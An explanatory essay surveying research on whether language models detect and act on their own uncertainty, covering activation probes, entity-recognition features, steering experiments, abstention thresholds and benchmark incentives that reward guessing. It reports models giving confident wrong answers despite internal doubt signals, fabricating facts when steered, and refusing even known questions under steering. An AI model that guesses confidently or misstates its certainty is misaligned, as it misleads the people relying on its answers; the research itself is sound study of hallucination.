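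A probe bypasses the model's words altogether. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in one layer after another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then marked the model's answers, and averaged the activations separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong. Call these averages *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ᵥ, let *μ* be the point midway between them, and let *w* = *μ*ᵣ − *μ*ᵥ. A new question with activations *h* gets the score

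score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖.

Suppose the activations were only two numbers long and averaged (3, 4) before right answers and (0, 0) before wrong ones. The midpoint is (1.5, 2). A new question with activations (3, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, 0), so its score is (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 0.9. The score is positive, which means the activations are closer to the average before right answers than to the average before wrong ones.

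A successful probe shows that a researcher with an answer key can extract information about the model's knowledge. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, just as activity in a brain region doesn't show that a judgment depends on that activity. Probes can still reveal more than the output does. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, token probabilities and self-reports both lose some of the information about confidence present just before a model answers.

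### Predicting success before answering

To obtain P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added a component to a model and trained the component to predict how often the model would answer a given question correctly. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A component trained only on trivia could help to identify which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions the model would get right, but its probabilities on these tasks poorly matched how often the model was correct.

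P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a relevant text with a question or a hint with a mathematics problem, although they had trained the component only on questions without such help. So P(IK) depended on the information in the prompt as well as on what the model had learned in training.

A component like this may have learned only which questions are hard for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data. Each model was only modestly better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general difficulty may account for much of what P(IK) measured.

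Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the same objection in a different way. They compared their probe with a predictor that used a numerical summary of the question's text and nothing from inside the model. On trivia, the text-based predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better when the researchers applied both methods, still trained on trivia, to new topics. On questions about which country a city is in, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text-based predictor. It also did better for all six models on the birth years of notable people. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about the model's own knowledge that isn't in the wording of the question.

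Some of these models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that led to this reply had the lowest probe scores, lower than those the models answered wrongly. The researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they built the probe, which would explain why these questions scored low, but not why they scored lower than the other errors. These models seem to have guessed when the signal was low and abstained only when it was very low.

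High scores could be misleading. Mistral 7B, one of the six models, said that A. A. Milne, who created Winnie-the-Pooh, was born in 1892 instead of 1882. The question had one of the highest scores among those the model got wrong. Milne is famous, and a model could easily recognise his name without having learned the year.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Part of the early signal appears to be recognition of names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) questioned two of Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

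They then examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into many features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to a concept that people can identify. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only on one group. A "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features distinguished known from unknown names for players, films, cities and songs.

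Ferrando and colleagues also changed the strength of these features, a technique called steering. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model so that it could no longer express this feature, refusals fell sharply. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature. Steering had less effect on the larger Gemma model and on a model from Meta's Llama family.

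The same features affected how the model retrieved facts. Models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one token to another, such as from a player's name to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name, even when the name was famous. So the feature seems to suppress the retrieval of facts as well as encourage a refusal.

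The model's self-reports were much less informative than its features. When asked to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew a particular player or song, the smaller model tended to answer yes even if the name was unknown. An experimenter who relied on those answers would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

In a related experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that another small Gemma model had answered rather than refused. A feature active just before the reply separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown, for example that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So some of the model's wrong answers followed a detectable sign of uncertainty.

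Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognizing a subject affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. If the question concerns something the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress the refusal and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the refusal isn't suppressed and the model declines to name his sport. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently said that Batkin played chess.

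A model that works this way declines unless something indicates that it knows the answer, so it doesn't have to detect its ignorance. It can invent an answer when that indication is false, such as when it recognises a name but has no relevant fact about it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

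Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. The weaker activity may have reflected some doubt, but it was still enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, Claude declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

This closely resembles the case of Moscovitch's patient who confabulated about places in Toronto that he half recognised. The evidence from Claude is also limited, since it comes from a few prompts to one model. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

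A model can also recognise a name and still get the facts about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal follow-up on an internet forum, reports that the smaller Gemma model has entity features that are shared across languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering worked on this false answer too.

### Wrong answers that look like knowledge

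*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that models can tell when they are wrong. It argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. A model may have to guess where Brenda Johnston was born because it knows nothing about her. But it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, because it has often seen Obama and Chicago mentioned together.

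To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 factual questions to both LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name in the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, because it depended strongly on the name. They called the other errors unassociated. LLaMA made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated.

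They then tested how well several measures could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for LLaMA:

| Measure | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The probability the model assigned to its answer was good for detecting unassociated errors but useless for detecting associated ones. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested had a similar weakness on misleading questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. People who answer Sydney are presumably also relying on a strong but misleading association.

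The associated errors resembled correct recall even in measurements that Cheang and colleagues hadn't used to select them, including the strength of the model's response to the name. Some resemblance isn't surprising, because the researchers chose these errors for being similar to correct recall in one respect. The best probe still did better than chance on the errors, with an AUROC of 0.69, so the models carried a weak signal of the mistake. The experiments used only two small models and can't show whether the signal is stronger in large ones.

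Even if their conclusion is right, a model could still use this signal to abstain. To say "I don't know" about Brenda Johnston, it only has to register that it has recalled nothing about her, not detect that "Portland" is false. A signal of recall is enough for this, and it was strong for the 84% of LLaMA's errors that were unassociated. But it is a poor substitute for a feeling of rightness, because a false association produces it too.

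Associated errors are more common with popular subjects, making up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular. It is also harder to train the model to refuse the questions that lead to them. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to them.

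Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three small models each question six times and selected the questions that a model got right every time. When they then changed the instructions that came before the question, the models got between 3% and 14% of the selected questions wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

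Steering provided some evidence that the models still had the knowledge when they answered incorrectly. Simhi and colleagues steered the models by shifting their activity towards the pattern that accompanied correct answers. On trivia questions, this corrected between 13% and 21% of the errors on questions the models could answer, but less than 8% of the errors on questions they had failed every time.

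Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite this knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model and set-up. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) similarly reports that about a fifth of a Mistral model's errors under one set of instructions passed the threshold for certainty. Some errors in that study had both a high token probability and a low semantic entropy, so neither measure would have given any warning.

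The models were able to answer in these cases, so "I don't know" would not have been the right reply. The errors still matter here because they show that a model can be certain and consistent without having retrieved what it knows, which limits what a high score can prove. Simhi and colleagues also built probes to catch these high-certainty errors, but the probes did only 1% to 5% better than existing methods.

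### How far the signal carries

If a model had a single, general signal of not knowing, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. The trivia probes built by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also worked on questions about cities and birth years and on simple sums. They worked less well on questions about Olympic medal winners, where their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.77. On school mathematics problems that take several steps, it was between 0.50 and 0.60, which is close to chance. Before a model starts a long calculation, it may have no way to tell that it will make a mistake partway through, whereas with a trivia question, whether it can recall the fact is already settled before it answers.

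Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran a broader test on six recent, publicly released models. They compared three reasons why a question might have no answer: a mathematics problem leaves out a quantity, a passage doesn't contain the requested information, or nobody knows the answer. They used two sets of questions for each reason so that they could train a probe on one set and test it on the other.

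The probes transferred well between sets of questions that were unanswerable for the same reason. AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between the two sets of mathematics problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two sets of passages. Wording can't explain these results, because in one of the mathematics sets each unanswerable problem was a lightly edited copy of an answerable one, and a classifier given only the words failed completely.

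Probes transferred erratically between different reasons for not knowing. AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.94 for transfer between mathematics and passages, in either direction, depending on the model, the layer and the question sets. Probes for questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, were almost perfect on their own set but scored between 0.46 and 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets.

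That failure might suggest that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the question leaves something out", but the probes may also have partly learned how questions that nobody can answer are worded. A classifier that saw only the words also reached 0.94 on those questions. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the wording could predict, transfer to the mathematics problems improved noticeably in three of the six models. They consider the matter unresolved, which seems right.

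Probes had even more trouble with conversations. Kamiński and colleagues had a simulated user reveal the details of a task one message at a time, and checked whether probes trained on single questions could detect when the model had enough information. In the layers where the probes normally worked best, they performed at or below chance in three of the four models. In at least 74% of conversations, the probes indicated too early that the information was complete, usually by one or two messages. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the user's words.

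No one could answer any of these questions. A probe can detect that a problem lacks a number without detecting anything about what the model has learned. The transfer from trivia to cities and birth years is better evidence of self-knowledge, because other models might well know the answers that a particular model lacks.

Language models carry the clearest signal that they do not know when they have learned little or nothing about the subject. The signal is also clear when a question lacks information needed to answer it, at least if it is a single, self-contained question. The signal is weak or misleading when a familiar name brings up a plausible association, and it is often absent before a long calculation. Confabulating patients show a similar difference between questions about Princess Lolita, about whom nothing comes to mind, and questions about yesterday at the office, about which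 something does.

Most of the models in these experiments were small. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models, but the behaviour of those models provides some indirect evidence. In the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 4 Carbon could not have chosen so well which questions to skip without a fairly accurate signal, even though half-familiar subjects like those in the test should produce only a weak signal. GPT-6.2 Astra, which guessed far more often, may lack such a signal for those questions, or it may have one that does not stop it from answering.

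## Do models act on the signal they have?

The heedless respondent in the hundred-question example had low confidence in its wrong answers and gave them anyway. To find out whether a real model does the same, researchers have to measure its confidence and its decision to answer separately, or change its confidence and see whether the decision also changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes both kinds of experiment. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and four colleagues ran them on four models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

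### Offering a way out

The models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the first round a model had to choose an option, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers took the probability the model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. They used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities so that they matched the model's accuracy better.

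In the second round, a fifth option allowed the model to abstain. GPT-4o now got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. The researchers tried to predict these abstentions from its confidence in the first round, when it had no chance to abstain. The simplest version of their model is

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C *C*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ turns any number into a probability. β₀ sets the overall tendency to abstain, and β_C is the effect of confidence. For GPT-4o, the fitted values were β₀ = 2.746 and β_C = −4.871, so it would abstain 78% of the time at a confidence of 0.3 and 16% of the time at 0.9.

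The language model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. This is −β₀/β_C, or 0.56 with these values. Kumaran and colleagues give a threshold of about 77%, from a version of the regression that also includes question difficulty. But difficulty added very little to the prediction, so it is hard to see why including it would move the threshold by about 20 points, and the exact figure remains uncertain.

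Confidence was the strongest predictor of abstention tested. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how much relevant text a Wikipedia search returned. But confidence alone predicted abstention rather poorly, scoring 0.106 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Low scores are common for yes-or-no decisions, but this one leaves plenty of room for other influences.

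### Actual and ideal use of confidence

When GPT-4o could abstain, 69.1% of the answers it gave were right. If it had skipped questions at random, the figure would have stayed at about 63.7%. It could have done much better by answering only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident. Kumaran and colleagues don't calculate how much better, but the estimate below uses their figures.

Suppose that confidence, on some suitable scale, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both right and wrong answers, and that the average for right answers is higher by *d*. Then AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-4o's AUROC on these questions was 0.746, which gives *d* = 0.94. If the model answers whenever its confidence is above a cut-off *c*, the share of questions it answers is

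0.637 × Φ(*d* − *c*) + 0.363 × Φ(−*c*).

The first term is the right answers and the second is the wrong ones. For the total to equal 0.434, *c* must be about 0.79. The right answers then make up 0.356 and the wrong ones 0.078, so 82% of the answers given would be right. The study's main text quotes an AUROC of 0.90, which would raise that share to 94%, but that AUROC comes from the separate questions used for rescaling.

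The same calculation works for two of the other models. The table excludes Gemma because its published second-round results contradict each other.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Questions answered when free to abstain | Right among those answers | Right with ideal use of confidence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 43% | 69% | 82% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 18% | 77% | 86% |
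| Qwen 80B | 66% | 56% | 71% | 78% |

GPT-4o achieved about 30% of the possible improvement, and the other two models achieved nearly half. GPT-4o's gap is too large to be explained by rounding or by small errors in the normal approximation, although its preferred answer did change between the rounds on 18% of questions. Its confidence affected its decisions, but it left much of the information in that confidence unused.

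One reason is that the model's tendency to abstain changed so gradually with its confidence. A model that sometimes answers at a confidence of 0.3 and sometimes abstains at 0.9 gives some poor answers and withholds some good ones. The instructions may have made this worse by warning that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them did, and by telling the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Some abstentions may have come from looking for trick questions rather than from doubt about the answer.

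### Turning confidence up and down

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations researchers can access. They picked 25 questions on which Gemma was much more likely to answer than to abstain and 25 on which it was only slightly more likely to answer. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other to get a "confidence direction", which they could add to or subtract from Gemma's activations on new questions.

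Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 questions. The strongest steering towards confidence lowered this to 7.0%, and the strongest steering away from confidence raised it to 66.5%.

Steering might have changed Gemma's confidence or how much confidence it needed before answering. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to the first and 26% to the second. These percentages are less informative than they look, because the analysis defined a change in confidence as a shift of probability from the abstention option to the best of the four answers. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so a large enough shift of this kind amounts to deciding to answer. The researchers had also built the steering direction from the same contrast between answering and abstaining. The direction clearly controls abstention, but it is not necessarily an estimate of whether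 Gemma is right.

The accuracy figures strengthen this doubt. When steered most strongly away from confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards it, Gemma answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If the larger set of answers included the smaller one, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. Steering greatly changed how many questions Gemma answered, but Gemma was not very good at choosing which ones to answer.

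A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids part of the problem. Kumaran steered the newer Gemma 4 31B with two directions taken from its activations just after it had answered, before anyone had mentioned abstaining. One direction separated high-probability answers from low-probability ones, and the other separated answers that Gemma, when asked, had rated as more certain from those it had rated as less certain. After Kumaran removed the overlap between the directions, steering with either one still changed how often Gemma abstained. This is better evidence that confidence affects the decision, because Kumaran built the directions without using Gemma's choices between answering and abstaining.

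### Telling the model where to draw the line

Kumaran and colleagues also set the threshold themselves. They told each model to answer only if it was more than *T*% confident, and otherwise to choose a fifth option that meant asking an all-knowing adviser. *T* ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The formula gains a term for the instructed threshold and another for the difficulty of the question, *D*:

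Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_T *T* + β_C *C* + β_D *D*).

Here *C* is a percentage, like *T*. Setting the expression in brackets to zero gives the instructed threshold at which a model with confidence *C* is equally likely to answer or abstain. Difficulty hardly matters for GPT-4o, and without it the result is

*T*₅₀ = 1.80 *C* − 97.6.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have *T*₅₀ = *C*. For example, it would give an answer held at 80% confidence until the instructed threshold passed 80. GPT-4o abstained on half of such answers when the threshold was about 46. The figure was 54 for Gemma, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek came closest to treating its confidence and the instructed threshold as numbers on the same scale.

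The models roughly followed the instruction. GPT-4o's abstentions depended about equally on the instructed threshold and its confidence from the first round. However, each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of its answers by only about one percentage point, so when it abstained more, it withheld many right answers along with the wrong ones. GPT-4o falls somewhere between the flat respondent and the heedless one.

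The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the choice. Gemma, given the same instructions as GPT-4o, abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions and used the one that worked best.

This selection matters for the comparison with confabulating patients, because a model that almost never abstains, whatever its confidence, is the kind that might have a signal and ignore it. The results describe how confidence works in models that do abstain, and provide little evidence about Llama. The questions were also all multiple-choice, and the models had to reply with a single number without reasoning first.

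### Confidence in the wrong answers

After the first round, the models also rated their confidence in their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the option probabilities). Yet they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the option probabilities. The decision to abstain therefore seemed to depend partly on something only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

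In the follow-up, Kumaran tested this on eight models, four of which reason at length before answering. The questions included free-form ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Each model answered and rated its confidence without being told about the next step. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know".

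In every combination of model and question set, the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But their ratings predicted which answers they would withdraw better than which answers were wrong, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. This difference also appeared in reasoning models, and it remained when a neutral prompt replaced the one that urged caution. On average, the option probabilities did not predict withdrawals better than errors.

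The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested also showed a difference like this. Anyone who answers when their confidence is high enough will show it, because the decision follows directly from confidence, while correctness also depends on whether the person has the facts right.

Kumaran anticipates this objection. For the models that don't reason at length, he removed from the confidence ratings everything the option probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted withdrawal, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. He concludes that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand by an answer more than its estimate of whether the answer is right.

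The result also fits a less surprising explanation. A model that wrongly judges an answer to be solid will rate it highly and then stand by it. In this analysis, an error shared by the rating and the decision would look the same as a separate "readiness to commit". Under both explanations, the models act on a signal that is partly unrelated to the truth, much as the students did on misleading questions.

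Gemma 4's activations support the same conclusion. Kumaran recorded them immediately after each answer, before the model was given the option to withdraw it. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later withdraw the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. Gemma 4 therefore acted very consistently on an internal state that was a mediocre indicator of its mistakes.

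### Raising the penalty

The results so far suggest that a model's confidence influences whether it abstains, but the results of a test with explicit penalties were much less favourable. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would earn nothing. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, so the best confidence threshold for answering ranged from about 9% to 99%.

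As the penalty rose, the models went on answering nearly every question, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. The Haifa students, by contrast, became more cautious when the penalty was higher.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how each model would have scored if a simple rule had decided whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the best threshold. The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which puts different penalties on the same scale.

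| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual score | Score if its own confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.84 | −0.19 |

All four would have lost far fewer points by acting on the confidence they had reported. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that models have a signal they don't use. But the signal was poor. Even with ideal use of their own confidence, all ten models would have scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, so many wrong answers still passed a high confidence threshold.

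The prompt may have contributed to the result. After describing the scoring, it used the phrase "your best answer", which could easily sound like a request to answer. The models also had to work out the threshold, whereas Kumaran and colleagues stated it as a percentage. In Kumaran's follow-up, the models decided whether to abstain in a separate step, with an answer already in front of them, and abstained on between 4% and 83% of questions under the standard prompt. Models may use their confidence more readily when reviewing an existing answer than when answering and judging in a single reply. Nobody has yet tested this by changing only whether the two steps are separate.

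The most recent models in the penalty experiment date from late 2025, so the results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would respond to a penalty.

### Bets and searches

Abstaining is only one way to act on doubt. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on others. In one experiment, the models estimated how likely various future events were, then were told a prediction market's odds on the same events and placed bets. No model chose the side its own estimate implied was undervalued in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates more often than not.

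Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin toss. But the market odds are also evidence, and a sensible forecaster might change her mind on seeing them. Although the prompt stressed that the models should bet according to their own beliefs, the bets are an imperfect test of whether a model ignores its confidence.

Another of their experiments tested something closer to saying "I don't know". The models answered free-form trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII is said to have approved for Christians in 1592. On a separate attempt, they could call a search tool instead of answering, and the prompt told them to do so only if they were unsure. The researchers checked whether a model searched more often as its confidence fell, without assuming any particular threshold.

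Most models acted on their confidence, but the relationship between confidence and action was moderate. It was close to zero for Mistral's self-reported confidence and for the probabilities of a small Llama model. Some models answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero. Better-calibrated models did not reliably act more consistently with their confidence. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across all the experiments, though with seven models this figure is very imprecise. Teaching a model to state its confidence accurately may therefore do little to make it act on that confidence.

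### Doubt that comes from outside

In long calculations the problem can be the reverse. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) had four small open models solve mathematics problems step by step and write down their confidence after each step. It used problems that a model solved only some of the time, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first mistake in each failed attempt.

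The models' stated confidence at the first mistake averaged between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same point in a solution, stated confidence separated sound from faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance. Theron then replaced the model's stated confidence at the step containing the mistake with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Inserting 10% rather than 95% raised the correction rate in all four models, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points.

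These models responded to a written doubt but hardly ever produced one themselves. They were also bad at judging whether a doubt was justified, so a doubt raised at the wrong moment could do more harm than good. When Theron inserted the low number after a correct step, the models often abandoned good reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points.

The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so their activations might have contained a warning that didn't appear in the text. But probes trained on trivia were close to chance on multi-step mathematics, so it is plausible that the activations contained no such warning here. The low number may also have worked simply because it made a correction the natural continuation of the text. That would still count as control, but it may not resemble what happens when the doubt is represented in a model's own activations.

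If models use their confidence badly, a program outside the model can use it for them. It can replace the answer with "I don't know" when the stated confidence falls below a threshold, as the rule in the penalty experiment did. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, a separate benchmark of self-knowledge, concludes that external support of this sort, not better self-knowledge, is the way to safer autonomous systems. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash suggest a limit to this approach, because an outside program can't supply information that the stated confidence lacks.

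Learning to predict text can give a model a usable internal signal that separates the familiar from the made-up without leading it to express doubt. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested GPT-2 XL, an early model trained to predict text but not further trained in how to respond to people. Fabricated history was about 2.5 times as surprising to the model as real history, as measured by the probabilities it gave to the words. Yet when it answered direct questions, phrases such as "not sure" and "I don't know" were not significantly more common for topics outside its training. The test used only 30 questions, and finding a false sentence surprising is different from detecting that an answer is missing.

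## Why would a model that registers doubt still guess?

Unlike GPT-2 XL, current models go through post-training after they learn to predict text. Post-training uses examples of good replies, people's ratings and rewards for checkable solutions. It could teach a model to abstain when its signal is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

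### How tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0. A model that always admits ignorance will score lower than an equally knowledgeable model that guesses.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the rule from the hundred-question example puts the best threshold, *t*, at *L*/(1 + *L*). Solving for the penalty gives

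*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Answering then gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence, breaks even at 75%, and loses 0.6 points at 60%. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. A test can create the same incentive by giving 0 points for errors and *t* points for abstaining.

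Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing some falsehoods gets 5 or 6.

Benchmarks can affect models even if nobody trains on them directly, because developers use the scores to choose data and methods and to decide which models to release. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8%.

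These incentives can't fully determine how much a model guesses. Developers face the same popular benchmarks, yet the rates in the Artificial Analysis test ranged from 4% to 59%.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for where false answers come from. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none.

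Their proof treats the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err꜀ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of real text and random falsehoods, then

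err ≥ 2 err꜀ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. So if nothing distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, a well-calibrated model has to produce errors.

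Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern predicts them. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of further birthdays would belong to people the model has not seen. A model that imitates how often text states a birthday will state one for these people too, and will nearly always be wrong. With *s* for the share that appear once and *N* for the number of training examples, the bound is

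err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

which holds with at least 99% probability. With *s* = 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract only about 0.01 in total. The model must then be wrong at least 19% of the time, less δ. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version that left out questions and abstentions.

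The argument doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable after post-training. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated in the proof's sense because it doesn't imitate ordinary text.

The bound also explains little about invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles.

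### An objection from the architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that better incentives could solve the problem. They blame the transformer architecture of current language models. In their view, a transformer has to continue the text, and its probabilities measure how well a continuation fits familiar patterns, not whether it is true. They argue that rewards could teach it the contexts in which people say "I don't know", but not to recognise its own ignorance. They propose an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

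A high probability doesn't guarantee truth, as the false association between Obama and Chicago showed, but a model doesn't need to detect truth to abstain. The small Llama and Gemma models carried a signal that they had recalled nothing. A model that has to produce text can still produce "I don't know". The success of an external check doesn't prove that an internal one is impossible.

### What post-training does to confidence

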